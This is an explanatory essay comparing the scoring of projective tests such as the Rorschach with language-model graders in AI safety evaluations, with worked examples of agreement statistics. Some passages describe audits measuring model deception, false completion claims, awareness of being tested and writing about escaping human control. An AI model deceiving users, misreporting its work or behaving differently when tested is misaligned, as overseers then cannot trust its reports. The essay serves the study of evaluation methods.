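# Scoring Free Text with Language Models: Lessons from the Reliability and Validity of Projective Tests

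## What is scored when people or language models code free text?

In a projective test, a person responds freely to something ambiguous, such as an inkblot or a vague picture, and a trained scorer turns the response into scores for personality traits. The Swiss psychiatrist Hermann Rorschach published the most famous of these tests in 1921. They were still widely used in the 1990s. *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques* (Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb, 2000), a long review of the evidence, cites a 1995 survey in which 82% of clinical psychologists reported giving the Rorschach at least occasionally, and a 1992 estimate that six million Rorschachs were given each year. Use has declined somewhat since then, but the tests remain common in clinics and schools.

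AI developers now use the same basic procedure when they give a language model an open-ended prompt and have a second language model score its response against written rules. They publish the scores as evidence about the safety of their new models.

Both procedures depend on coding, which means assigning a category or number to a piece of text by written rules. These rules are called a rubric, though projective testers call theirs a scoring manual, and consumer researchers, who code texts such as interviews and product reviews, call theirs a codebook. Whoever applies the rules is a rater. A human rater is called a scorer or coder, and a language model rater is called a grader (developers also say "autograder" or "judge").

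### What the scorer writes down

The Rorschach consists of ten symmetrical inkblots, five in black and white and five with colour. The examiner hands over one card at a time and asks what it looks like. In a second pass, called the inquiry, the examiner reminds the person of each answer and asks where on the blot they saw it and what made it look like that. *Projective Personality Testing*, a textbook chapter, notes that the inquiry alone can take an hour or more. Much of the scoring depends on the inquiry. The scorer records each answer's location (the whole blot, a part of it, or the white space), its content, and its determinants, which are the properties of the blot that prompted it, such as form, colour, shading or apparent movement. If two people see a bat, one because of the outline and the other because the blot is black, their answers get the same content code but different determinant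 codes. Several competing manuals existed until John Exner standardised administration and scoring in 1974 with his Comprehensive System.

Christiana Morgan and Henry Murray introduced the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT) in 1935. Its cards show people in ambiguous social situations. The examiner asks the client to tell a story that covers what is happening, what the characters are thinking and feeling, what led up to the scene, and how it ends. Clinicians write the story down and look for themes that recur across cards and for the character the client seems to identify with. They tend to pick cards that relate to the client's difficulties, so two clients may not see the same pictures.

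Motivation researchers developed a more tightly controlled version, the Picture Story Exercise. Every participant writes stories about the same few pictures, usually under a time limit, and coders go through the stories sentence by sentence, marking imagery that expresses a motive such as achievement, power or affiliation. For example, they would mark a sentence for achievement if an engineer longs to build a better engine than anyone before her, but not if she only sits at her desk. The total, usually corrected for story length, is the person's motive score.

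Sentence-completion tests give respondents the beginning of a sentence to finish. One beginning in the Washington University Sentence Completion Test, by the psychologist Jane Loevinger, is "If my mother...". The test's manual lists sample completions for each level of "ego development", roughly how maturely a person understands themselves and others. The scorer finds the samples closest to each completion, assigns it their level, and combines the levels into an overall rating.

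Scoring free text involves two separate steps. A scorer codes the text, and then somebody interprets the codes. Rorschach interpreters have traditionally taken answers involving movement as a sign of intelligence and a lack of colour as a sign of depression. A scorer can be right that an answer involves movement even if movement is not a sign of intelligence.

### The projective hypothesis

The projective hypothesis is supposed to justify the second step. It goes back to a 1939 paper by Lawrence Frank and holds that whatever a person does with an ambiguous stimulus reveals important aspects of their personality. By this reasoning, a bat seen in an inkblot must come from the viewer, since the inkblot contains none, and an examiner can use it to infer something about the viewer's personality.

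This is different from Freud's idea of projection, though the two are easily confused. Freud meant a defence mechanism by which people unconsciously attribute their own bad traits and impulses to others. Lilienfeld and colleagues report that most laboratory studies of it offer little evidence that seeing one's faults in other people reduces anxiety or keeps one unaware of having those faults. The Rorschach does not depend on Freud's idea, so these findings do not by themselves count against the test.

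Most projective techniques need only a much weaker claim, that people's characters, needs and experiences influence how they interpret ambiguous things. Psychologists call this generalised or assimilative projection, and hardly anyone disputes it. For example, a nurse and a burglar will probably tell different stories about a picture of a dark corridor.

Even if personality affects interpretation, an examiner still doesn't know which interpretations go with which traits, how strong the connection is, or how to tell it apart from the effect of a film the person saw the night before. Each link, such as the one from movement to intelligence, is a separate empirical claim that needs its own evidence.

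Proponents of projective tests argue that this indirect approach gets around people's conscious defences and reveals things that they can't or won't report about themselves. Whether or not that holds for humans, evaluators of AI systems have a similar reason not to rely on direct questions, because a model that would deceive its users might also deny it when asked.

### The parts of a grader

A grader typically receives the prompt given to the tested model, the model's response and a rubric, then returns a verdict. *LLM judges on trial*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that language models are used as graders because human grading is slow and expensive and the volume of evaluations has grown. The post distinguishes binary verdicts (pass or fail), ordinal verdicts (such as rating an answer's coherence from 1 to 10) and counts (such as the number of mistakes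 in an answer).

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on safety and capabilities published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes several graders. The two are one underlying model with different sets of safeguards. One of the simplest graders gives a yes or no answer. Anthropic used it to measure how often the model, during training, wrote about how something would grade its work. It gave an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, a description of this "grader awareness" and the full transcript, and asked whether the description applied. The rubric excluded cases where the prompt had already mentioned the grading, and scoring manuals for humans contain many rules like this.

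The automated behavioral audit in the same document is far larger. An investigator model starts from one of about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. It writes the user's messages and the standing instructions for the tested model, and it can introduce tools, make up their results, or rewind the conversation and try something else. Anthropic ran about 4,100 of these sessions for each model it tested. A judge model then scored every transcript out of 10 on several dozen dimensions, and Anthropic averaged the scores across sessions. The judge, Claude Mythos 5, was also one of the two investigators, so it scored some of the sessions it had run itself. Three weeks later, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) called the audit the most comprehensive alignment test the company runs, alignment being the match between a model's behavior and what its developers intend.

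The parts line up as follows.

| Part | Projective test | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | Respondent | Tested model |
| What sets it off | Card or sentence stem | Prompt or simulated scenario |
| Rules for coding | Scoring manual | Rubric |
| Rater | Trained scorer | Grader |
| Result | Codes, combined into a trait score | Verdicts, often averaged over many transcripts |

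Lilienfeld and colleagues hesitate to call most projective techniques "tests" because, as clinicians commonly use them, they lack standard stimuli and instructions, systematic scoring rules, and norms (other people's scores for comparison). The audit partly meets these criteria. Every model faces the same list of scenarios, and the judge has a definition for each dimension. But the investigator improvises, so no two models have quite the same conversation, which is a little like a TAT examiner choosing cards to suit the client. The scores of earlier models have to serve as norms.

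### Feature, act, disposition

Raters can code the same text at very different depths. In an invented example, an employee asks a model how to get around the web filter on an office computer. The model replies that bypassing the filter could lead to disciplinary action, that it has no information about how such filters work, and that it can't help.

The shallowest level of scoring covers what the text states outright, such as whether the response contains a warning. Content analysts call this manifest content. A rater needs only the response to code it, and two careful readers will rarely disagree.

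One level down, the rater codes whether the response refuses. A refusal is an act, so the rater has to know what the user asked for. The rater also needs a rule for mixed cases, which are not rare. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model declined to name the injection dose that a user wanted, then described specific ways of making an injection safer. The wording is a refusal, but Anthropic deliberately grades this test conservatively, and many responses of this kind counted against the model for their procedural detail, even where they actively discouraged drug use. Its tests on influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion) have an explicit rule that partial help towards a harmful outcome counts as harmful. Another laboratory could reasonably write a different rule, and it would then get a different number from the same transcripts. The main safety measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra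 System Card* (2026) is the share of cases in which the response and actions stay within the company's policies. Because policies and graders change over time, OpenAI advises against directly comparing the new scores with those in its earlier system cards.

The code that requires the most inference would be that the model is deceptive. Some evidence supports it, because a model trained on much of the public internet almost certainly has information about web filters, which would make its claim of ignorance false. But the false claim might be a stock phrase left over from training, a mistake about what information the model has, or an attempt to mislead. Even a single deliberate lie wouldn't establish a tendency to lie. The code names a disposition and depends on latent content, because the rater must infer what information the model had, whether it was trying to mislead, and what it would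 do elsewhere, none of which is in the text.

A good rubric can settle most disputes about acts by defining its terms. If the rules are public, they can count partial help as harm without misleading anyone. Definitions don't solve the problem for dispositions, because readers bring their own understanding of the words. If a laboratory counted any false claim of ignorance as deceptiveness, its graders would probably agree much more often, but readers of the results would still take "deceptive" in its ordinary sense.

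Anthropic's audit has dimensions at more than one of these depths. "False completion claims" means saying that a task is finished or verified when it isn't, an act the judge can often check against the record of what the model did. "User deception" has to be intentional, so the judge must infer intent. "Evidence of misaligned goals" covers cases where the model shows, "directly or indirectly", that it is inclined to work against its users, Anthropic or others. "Indirect evidence of misalignment" covers models that seem misaligned without having done anything harmful, for instance because they discuss unwanted goals. To score this last dimension, a rater infers a hidden trait from free text produced in an open-ended situation, much as a rater does with the TAT.

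Scoring text for dispositions closely resembles projective testing, so the classic warning about the TAT applies here too. People who tell violent stories are not necessarily violent, and *Projective Personality Testing* gives the horror novelist Stephen King as an example. A model that writes about escaping human control may be showing a tendency, or it may be writing the kind of story the scenario called for.

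The comparison with projective tests is weak for manifest features, such as whether a response contains a warning, because scoring them requires no projective hypothesis and no inference about a hidden trait. It is also fairly weak for acts such as refusals. A Rorschach answer matters only as a sign of something else, whereas a refusal is a sample of the behaviour that the evaluator wants to know about. Whether the model would refuse in the same way outside the test is still a real question, but generalising from some refusals to others is a much smaller inference than judging someone's personality from what they see in an inkblot.

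Some evaluators of AI systems also have a kind of evidence that no Rorschach scorer had. For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator review the audit transcripts with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scored inner states from 1 to 10. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a 1 means that the readouts show no trace of the state, 2 to 5 means weak evidence or a state unconnected to anything the model does, and 6 or more means that the readouts tie the state to a concrete choice. On awareness of being in a test, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher. The readouts are an advantage over text alone, but a judge still has to use a rubric to infer what they mean.

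### Reliability and validity

Psychologists ask two things of any score: whether it is consistent, and whether it supports the conclusions that people draw from it. Classical test theory, the standard account of the first, starts from one equation:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average that a respondent would get if the measurement could be repeated endlessly under comparable conditions. Error is whatever pushes a single score away from that average. As long as errors are unrelated to true scores, the variances add up in the same way, and reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. Suppose that the deception scores of a group of models have a variance of 4, and that error accounts for 1 of it. Reliability is then 3/4, or 0.75. (Agreement between raters bears on this, but it is a different quantity.)

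Unreliability puts a ceiling on what a score can predict. Take some outside criterion, say the number of confirmed incidents after each model's release. Random error has nothing to do with that number, so whatever relation the observed score has with the criterion comes through the true score. But error still adds to the spread of the observed scores, and a correlation divides by that spread. The result is

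correlation of observed score with criterion = correlation of true score with criterion × √reliability

Because no correlation can exceed 1, the correlation between a score and a criterion can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability, even if the true score tracks the criterion perfectly. That ceiling is about 0.87 at a reliability of 0.75 and 0.50 at a reliability of 0.25, and error in the criterion lowers it further. This assumes that errors in the score are unrelated to errors in the criterion. If the same grader produces both, its quirks may affect both, which can make the correlation too high.

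A highly reliable score need not be correct, because the "true score" is only a long-run average. AISI notes that some studies have found graders to favour longer outputs. If a grader always gives longer answers better marks, that bias is part of the true score, not random error, so the measured reliability may still be excellent.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular use of a score, so the same score can be valid for one use and invalid for another. For example, Lilienfeld and colleagues write that some scores from human figure drawings may be moderately valid as indicators of artistic ability or intelligence, but largely or entirely invalid as indicators of mental disorder. Similarly, a refusal rate can be sound evidence of how often a model refuses a certain kind of request, but almost worthless as evidence of its honesty.

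Anthropic treats the scores from its own audit as useful mainly for comparing models with one another. The judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, so even a conversation about personal finance gets a score for harmful sexual content, and the averages therefore depend on the mix of scenarios. Using an average of 2 out of 10 for deception to measure how often a model deceives people in ordinary use would require separate evidence.

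## How is agreement between scorers calculated?

Suppose two raters each label the same 1,000 model outputs as safe or unsafe. Both label 10 as unsafe and 940 as safe, and each flags another 25 as unsafe that the other labels safe. Their agreement is high, at 95%, but each rater confirmed only 10 of the 35 outputs that the other flagged.

Now suppose that they label a second batch, in which unsafe outputs are as common as safe ones.

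| Verdicts | Rare set | Even set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say unsafe | 10 | 475 |
| Both say safe | 940 | 475 |
| Only the first rater says unsafe | 25 | 25 |
| Only the second rater says unsafe | 25 | 25 |
| Percent agreement | 95% | 95% |

Agreement is again 95%, but here each rater flagged 500 outputs and the other confirmed 475 of them. Statisticians have devised many coefficients that distinguish such cases. *Content Analysis in Mass Communication* (Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken, 2002) cites a 1988 count of 39 for coding into categories alone. Most of the popular coefficients are variations on a single idea.

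### Correcting for chance

Percent agreement is the number of items that both raters coded alike, divided by the number of items. Raters can agree without reading anything. Two raters who pick categories at random will agree on about half the items if there are two categories, and about a third if there are three. They can agree even more often without reading when one category dominates. In the rare set, a grader that labelled every output safe would agree with either rater 96.5% of the time, which is more often than the two raters agree with each other.

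Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi both correct for this with the same formula:

coefficient = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The numerator is the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. The two coefficients differ only in how they estimate the agreement expected by chance.

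Cohen's kappa, from 1960, uses each rater's own labelling rate. If the first rater labels a share p₁ of the outputs unsafe and the second a share p₂, and their labels have nothing to do with each other, then

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Observed agreement is 95% in both sets, but the agreement expected by chance differs. In the rare set, both rates are 0.035, so expected agreement is 0.035² + 0.965², or 0.9325. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.9325) / (1 − 0.9325), or about 0.26, which means the raters achieved roughly a quarter of the possible agreement beyond chance. In the even set, both rates are 0.5, so expected agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.95 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.90.

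Scott's pi, from 1955, uses a single pooled rate p, the average of p₁ and p₂:

expected agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Pi equals kappa when the two raters flag equally often, as here, and otherwise kappa is higher. If the first rater had made all 50 of the unsafe verdicts given by only one rater in the rare set, the two raters' flagging rates would be 6% and 1%. Pi would stay at 0.26 and kappa would rise to 0.27, although the raters would now differ systematically. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves generally that, for a given level of observed agreement, kappa is lower when raters use the categories at similar rates.

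Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, think this is less odd than it sounds. An optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst will rarely agree, but when they do, their advice deserves more trust than the same advice from two optimists. However, they recommend pi or Krippendorff's alpha for finding out whether a coding procedure would give the same results with other raters. They also note that the choice of coefficient seldom changes the value much.

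Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

For two raters and yes/no codes, Krippendorff's alpha is almost identical to pi, so it is also 0.26 in the rare set and 0.90 in the even one. Its advantage is that it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and researchers can decide how much each kind of disagreement counts. For scores out of 10, they commonly use the squared difference, so a 2 against a 3 counts as 1 and a 2 against a 9 counts as 49. Krippendorff's alpha is unrelated to Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the items of a test rank respondents. Lombard and colleagues warn against using Cronbach's alpha for agreement between coders, because it ignores differences in their average scores.

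### Agreement on numerical scores

For numerical scores, many researchers use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which divides the variation in scores by source. Part of the variation comes from real differences between items, part from some raters being harsher than others, and the remainder from everything else. There are two main versions:

consistency ICC = item variance / (item variance + remaining variance)

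absolute-agreement ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + remaining variance)

Say that one grader gives five transcripts deception scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another gives the same transcripts 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. They order the transcripts identically, so the consistency ICC is 1. But the item variance is 2.5 and the rater variance is 2, with nothing remaining, so the absolute-agreement ICC is 2.5 / 4.5, or 0.56. (These are values for a single rater. The ICC for an average over several raters is usually higher, so a paper has to specify which it reports.)

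Consistency is enough if one grader scores every model and the developer only needs to know which model scores lower. Absolute agreement matters if the developer changes graders between releases or sends every transcript above a fixed score to a human.

The two can differ widely in practice. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had thirteen graders, two of them simple text-matching rules, mark nine models' answers to trivia questions. Humans almost always agree about such answers. One small grader, Mistral 7B, had a pi of only 0.66 with human markers, yet its ranking of the nine models correlated 0.98 with theirs. Some graders that agreed with humans on more than 90% of answers still gave a model an overall score more than 10 points away from the human one.

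### The dispute over rare labels

A kappa of 0.26 could reflect poor agreement between the raters, or it could be an artefact of how few unsafe outputs there were. Many clinicians suspect the latter. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* gives an example in which two rheumatologists judge whether a disease has progressed on 46 radiographs. In both versions of the example they agree on 38 of the 46, but kappa is 0.63 when they see progression in 37% of cases and lower when they see it in 80%.

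The statistician Kilem Gwet goes further in *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* and objects to kappa's idea of chance. The formula gives the probability of agreement only if the two raters' labels are independent, and the labels of competent raters aren't, because both depend on what is in front of them. Some agreements are surely lucky, but it's hard to believe that luck could account for 93% agreement between people who were actually reading. Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, has the same form as kappa but takes

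expected agreement = 2p(1 − p)

for two categories, where p is again the pooled rate. This can never exceed 0.5, and it shrinks as a label becomes rarer. In the rare set it is only 0.07, so AC1 is 0.95. In the even set AC1 is 0.90, the same as kappa. The choice can matter with real diagnoses too. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757.

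Artstein and Poesio defend the low value. Reliable raters must be able to tell the categories apart, and when nearly every item belongs to one category, raters can agree most of the time without that ability. Reliability then depends on whether they agree on the rare label. When a label is rare and both raters use it equally often, kappa is approximately the share of one rater's rare labels that the other also assigned. In the rare set that share is 10/35, or 0.29, close to the kappa of 0.26.

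AC1 does badly on this test. Between the first rater and the grader that labels everything safe, kappa is 0 but AC1 is 0.96, slightly higher than the AC1 between two raters who agreed on 10 unsafe outputs. AC1 is therefore a poor way to validate a detector of rare behaviour, because a grader can get a near-perfect score without detecting anything.

Still, the critics are right that a low kappa doesn't prove that the raters are careless. Two raters might each mislabel a random 2.6% of both the safe and the unsafe outputs. If about 1% of the outputs are really unsafe, these raters will on average produce the rare set, which has a kappa of 0.26. If half are unsafe, the same raters with the same error rate will on average produce the even set, which has a kappa of 0.90. A flag is much less reliable in the rare set, where nearly three-quarters of each rater's flags are false alarms, compared with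 fewer than 3% in the even set.

Kappa measures how well particular raters sort particular material, so comparing kappas from material with different base rates is risky. In safety evaluations, the rare label is usually the one that matters, so a low kappa is worth taking seriously even when the label's low prevalence explains it.

Rare labels also make every estimate less precise. With 1,000 outputs, an approximate 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from 0.12 to 0.40 in the rare set and from 0.87 to 0.93 in the even set. Artstein and Poesio cite a rule from Klaus Krippendorff that each category should be common enough in the sample to yield at least five agreements by chance. A category that occurs at a rate of 3.5% needs a sample of about 4,100 outputs to meet this rule. Researchers can instead add outputs they already suspect are unsafe, but then the coefficient applies to the enriched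 sample, not the model's ordinary output.

Fixed thresholds also give limited guidance on how much agreement is enough. On the most familiar scale, by Landis and Koch, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these bands were arbitrary, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* says they shouldn't be applied to AC1. Content analysts have traditionally been stricter, requiring at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a grader agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of 664 rubric items, with a kappa of 0.76. The paper calls this "substantial", but by the content analysts' convention it supports only tentative conclusions.

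Lombard and colleagues advise against ever relying on percent agreement alone. But in their own survey of 200 content analyses, they accepted a variable if alpha reached 0.70 or, failing that, if percent agreement reached 90%, a rule that the rare set would have passed.

### Six graders and six criteria

The same problem occurs with safety graders. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested six graders: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Command A. Each grader read a prompt with a model's response and answered six yes/no questions about whether the response refused, was safe, was helpful, explained its answer, gave enough warnings, and handled cultural details appropriately.

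The prompts covered two categories of harm. The first, "operational misuse", had 300 requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields, such as whether somebody deserves a loan. The second had 56 requests about more obvious harms, including violence, self-harm and crime. GPT-4o mini wrote all the responses. The researchers then machine-translated every prompt and response from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. For operational misuse, they also had GPT-4o mini rewrite each response in ten ways, such as making it more formal, more cautious or longer. They skipped this step for the second category because most of those responses were refusals or standard disclaimers.

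A consistent grader should give the same verdict on every version. On the safety of the operational-misuse responses, Command A's verdicts overlapped 98.67% across the six languages, but its alpha was 0.09. These figures imply that it gave the rarer verdict on less than 1% of the texts and that, when it did so in one language, it did so again in another only about one time in ten. GPT-4o mini gave the same safety verdict every time, so its overlap was 100% and its alpha was undefined. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest overlap of the six models, 80%, but the highest alpha, 0.58, because it used both labels often.

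The 98.67% is no evidence that Command A can recognise an unsafe response, and the 0.09 is weak evidence that it can't, since that figure rests on so few texts in the rarer category.

Rewording gave similar results. Command A's safety verdicts overlapped 98.37% across the paraphrases, but their alpha was 0.08. The graders were most consistent on refusal, where their alphas ranged from 0.63 to 0.82. Some changed verdicts may have been correct, because a more cautious paraphrase can contain something close to a warning. The researchers also did not have humans thoroughly check the translations and rewrites.

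Different graders also disagreed with one another. Alpha among the six graders for the safety of operational-misuse responses was slightly below zero in every language, with overlaps of 74% to 79%. In the violence category, alpha was between 0.42 and 0.61 for safety, about 0.9 for refusal, and near zero for cultural sensitivity. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that graders are better at spotting overt harm than at judging advice in regulated fields.

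Base rates explain part of that contrast. Refusals were almost absent from the operational-misuse responses, where alpha for refusal fell to between 0.05 and 0.60 even though the graders agreed more than 99% of the time. The disagreement about safety is harder to attribute to base rates, because raw agreement was also clearly lower than the roughly 90% in the violence category.

Much of the disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which agreed with the other graders on safety only 45% of the time. It marked most of the operational-misuse responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The rubric's examples of unsafe content included advice in regulated fields, where bad guidance can do damage, so Haiku may have been following the instructions more closely than the other graders.

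The study can't settle this because it had no gold labels, meaning codes that trained humans had established as correct, so it measures consistency and not accuracy. In one case, the model predicted a named woman's credit score without any caveat. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the English response safe and the Hindi translation unsafe, and a human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict. If Gemini had called both versions safe, it would have been consistent but wrong both times. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge: Why Inter-LLM Consensus Is Not Human Alignment* (2026), which compares 42 graders with human raters in eight Indian languages, states the general point in its subtitle.

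### Reporting the full table

No agreement coefficient shows which way a grader errs. If a human and a grader disagree on 50 outputs and the human is right each time, the grader may have raised 50 false alarms or missed 50 unsafe outputs. Missing unsafe outputs is far more dangerous, but percent agreement, kappa, pi, alpha and AC1 are the same in both cases if the other counts stay fixed. This is why Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, advise researchers to publish the full two-by-two table of verdicts, from which readers can calculate any coefficient they prefer.

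Reporting more coefficients may add no information. For yes/no verdicts, Rao and Callison-Burch show that five popular statistics (Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation) are always equal. Kappa does add information, because it equals phi only when both raters flag outputs at the same rate. In the version of the rare set where one rater made all 50 of the unsafe verdicts that the other didn't share, phi is 0.40 and kappa is 0.27, because one rater flagged 6% of outputs and the other flagged 1%.

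An audit of 24 papers on language-model graders found that researchers rarely explain how they treated ties, invalid outputs and verdicts of "cannot assess". These choices change the result. In one worked example with 100 items, kappa is 0.42 if researchers drop the "cannot assess" items, 0.39 if they count them as failures, and 0.37 if they treat them as a third category. A grader can also appear better by abstaining on difficult cases, so researchers should report the abstention rate with the coefficient.

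Pooling verdicts from different criteria has a similar effect. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a rubric with an easy criterion, where kappa is 0.9, and a hard and rarely met one, where it is 0.2. The average of the two kappas is 0.55, but a single kappa calculated from all the verdicts is about 0.85, which hides the poor agreement on the hard criterion. They recommend reporting both figures, along with agreement on each item's overall verdict. They also suggest calculating confidence intervals by resampling whole items, since a grader that misreads one response may get several criteria wrong.

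All of this advice assumes that the human labels are sound. According to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, many items have more than one reasonable rating. If researchers make each rater choose one and then combine the choices into a single gold label, they may mark the grader wrong for giving another reasonable rating.

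## Did trained scorers of projective tests agree with one another?

By the end of the 1960s, critics had many complaints about the Rorschach, including that scorers didn't agree. John Exner tried to fix this with his Comprehensive System, whose rules cover more than 100 features of an answer. He reportedly kept a scoring category only if agreement between scorers was at least 0.85. Textbooks repeated this claim, and for many years psychologists accepted it for the whole system.

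Exner's evidence was mostly percent agreement, which is a poor measure of reliability for rare codes. *The Comprehensive System for the Rorschach* (Wood, Nezworski and Stejskal, 1996) gives the example of a code for inanimate movement, such as a swaying tree, which scorers assign to about 5% of answers. Two scorers who each assigned it to a random 5% would agree on 90.5% of answers (0.05² + 0.95²). In the two studies Exner reported, scorers agreed on this code 93% and 95% of the time. If they also used it for 5% of answers, their kappas were only about 0.26 and 0.47. Exner's manual contained no agreement figures for several important scores, including the Schizophrenia Index.

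Weak evidence that scorers agreed doesn't show that they disagreed, though. Meyer, Hilsenroth and colleagues (2002) later calculated kappa for the same code directly in *An Examination of Interrater Reliability for Scoring the Rorschach Comprehensive System*, and found 0.80 between students and 0.90 between experienced scorers.

### The dispute over the Comprehensive System

Lilienfeld and colleagues report that only about half of the system's scores reached 0.85 in studies that corrected for chance. Their main example is a 2000 study by Acklin and colleagues, in which two graduate students scored 20 records from a clinical sample and 20 from a non-clinical one. Both students had advanced training in the system and at least three years' experience of coding. Across about 95 scores, the median ICC was in the low 0.80s in both samples, and the ICCs ranged from about 0.20 to 1.0.

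Clinicians draw serious conclusions from some of the scores with weak agreement. The ICC for the Schizophrenia Index was 0.45 in one sample and 0.56 in the other. For Adjusted D, which interpreters treat as a measure of self-control under stress, it was 0.53 and 0.68.

Gregory Meyer, a prominent defender of the test, had reached a more favourable result in 1997 by combining 16 published studies. His chance-corrected estimates of agreement ran from 0.72 to 0.96, with a median of 0.89. But these figures were for "segments", groups of related codes such as all the determinants or all the content codes. Wood and his co-authors objected that clinicians interpret individual scores, and that good agreement on a segment can hide poor agreement on a score inside it. They also criticised the formula Meyer had used to estimate kappa from published percentages.

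Meyer replied that segments are a strict test, because two scorers agree on a segment only if they assign every code in it identically. Raw agreement therefore can't be higher for a segment than for any code in it, but agreement corrected for chance can be. In the student sample that Meyer and colleagues later published, kappa was 0.74 for the content segment but only 0.26 for one of its rarer codes, which covers human emotions and sensations. The objection to segments was therefore sound, but the objection to the formula mattered much less, because the formula's estimates were all within 0.06 of the kappas that Meyer and colleagues calculated directly.

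The 2002 study, which Exner co-wrote, also reported figures for individual scores, as the critics had asked. It used four sets of real records.

| Scorers | Records | Median ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 66 | 0.85 |
| Experienced researchers | 65 | 0.96 |
| 95 clinicians, five to a record | 19 | 0.97 |
| Clinicians in daily practice, rechecked by researchers | 69 | 0.95 |

These medians exclude codes that scorers gave to fewer than 1 in 100 answers, because the coefficients for such rare codes are unstable. Among the students, the excluded codes had a median coefficient of only 0.49.

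When Meyer and colleagues combined the four sets, the ICC was 0.87 for both the Schizophrenia Index and Adjusted D, far above what Acklin had found. Part of the gap may be chance, since with 20 records an observed ICC of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.77. But agreement on the Schizophrenia Index was poor in both of Acklin's samples, and it was not very good among Meyer's own students either, with an ICC somewhere between 0.60 and 0.74.

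The two sides' data hardly conflict for less experienced scorers. The average ICCs in Acklin's samples were 0.78 and 0.80, and the average for Meyer's students was 0.82. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how high an ICC needs to be. Meyer and colleagues follow a convention that calls anything above 0.74 "excellent". Lilienfeld and colleagues accept 0.60 for research that compares groups, but doubt that anyone should use a score with an ICC below 0.80 to assess an individual. They note that the subtests of a standard adult intelligence test all reach at least 0.90. The stricter standard seems right for a custody hearing, where the result depends on one person's record and usually on one scorer.

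### The successor system

In 2011 Meyer and four colleagues introduced a replacement, the Rorschach Performance Assessment System (R-PAS). It keeps most of Exner's codes but has longer guidelines for the ones that scorers found difficult. Examiners also ask for "two, or maybe three" answers per card, so that the total number of answers varies less.

*An Inter-Rater Reliability Study for the Rorschach Performance Assessment System* (Viglione, Blume-Marcovici and colleagues, 2012) was the first study of agreement between scorers using this system. Kivisalu and colleagues published a second in 2016. *An Interrater Reliability Study of Rorschach Performance Assessment System (R–PAS)* (Pignolo, Giromini and colleagues, 2017) then tested agreement in Italy, and *Rorschach Performance Assessment System (R-PAS) Interrater Reliability in a Brazilian Adolescent Sample* (Schneider, Bandeira and Meyer,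 2020) tested it in Brazil.

| Study | Records | Scorers | Mean ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viglione and colleagues | 50 adults and children | Two graduate students trained by a developer of the system | 0.88 |
| Kivisalu and colleagues | 50 non-patients | The original examiner and a second coder | 0.78 |
| Pignolo and colleagues | 112 Italian patients and non-patients | Pairs from a group of five who had not yet passed the system's proficiency check | 0.78 |
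| Schneider and colleagues | 89 Brazilian adolescents | The lead author and seven proficient psychologists | 0.89 |

The two higher figures come from the studies co-written by a developer of the system. Better training could explain this as easily as bias, and the studies also differ in design. For instance, Kivisalu and colleagues compared the codes for each answer, while the others compared totals for each person, on which scorers usually agree more.

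Scorers again agreed less on rare codes. Vista, the code for answers in which shading gives an impression of depth, had an ICC of 0.44 in the first study and 0.32 in the second. It occurred only about seven times in the first study's 50 records, so a couple of disagreements would lower the coefficient sharply. Across all four studies, the ICC averaged 0.87 for common codes and 0.78 for rarer ones.

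### Stories and unfinished sentences

Coders of the Picture Story Exercise agree about as well as Rorschach scorers do. The supplement to Nilsson and colleagues' study of automated scoring, *Automatic Implicit Motives Codings are at Least as Accurate as Humans’*, lists ICCs from 17 papers in which humans coded stories for motives. In the four papers that clearly reported the reliability of a single coder, the average ICCs were 0.81 for achievement, 0.82 for affiliation and 0.75 for power. Across all 17 papers, most of the ICCs for achievement were between 0.80 and 0.90.

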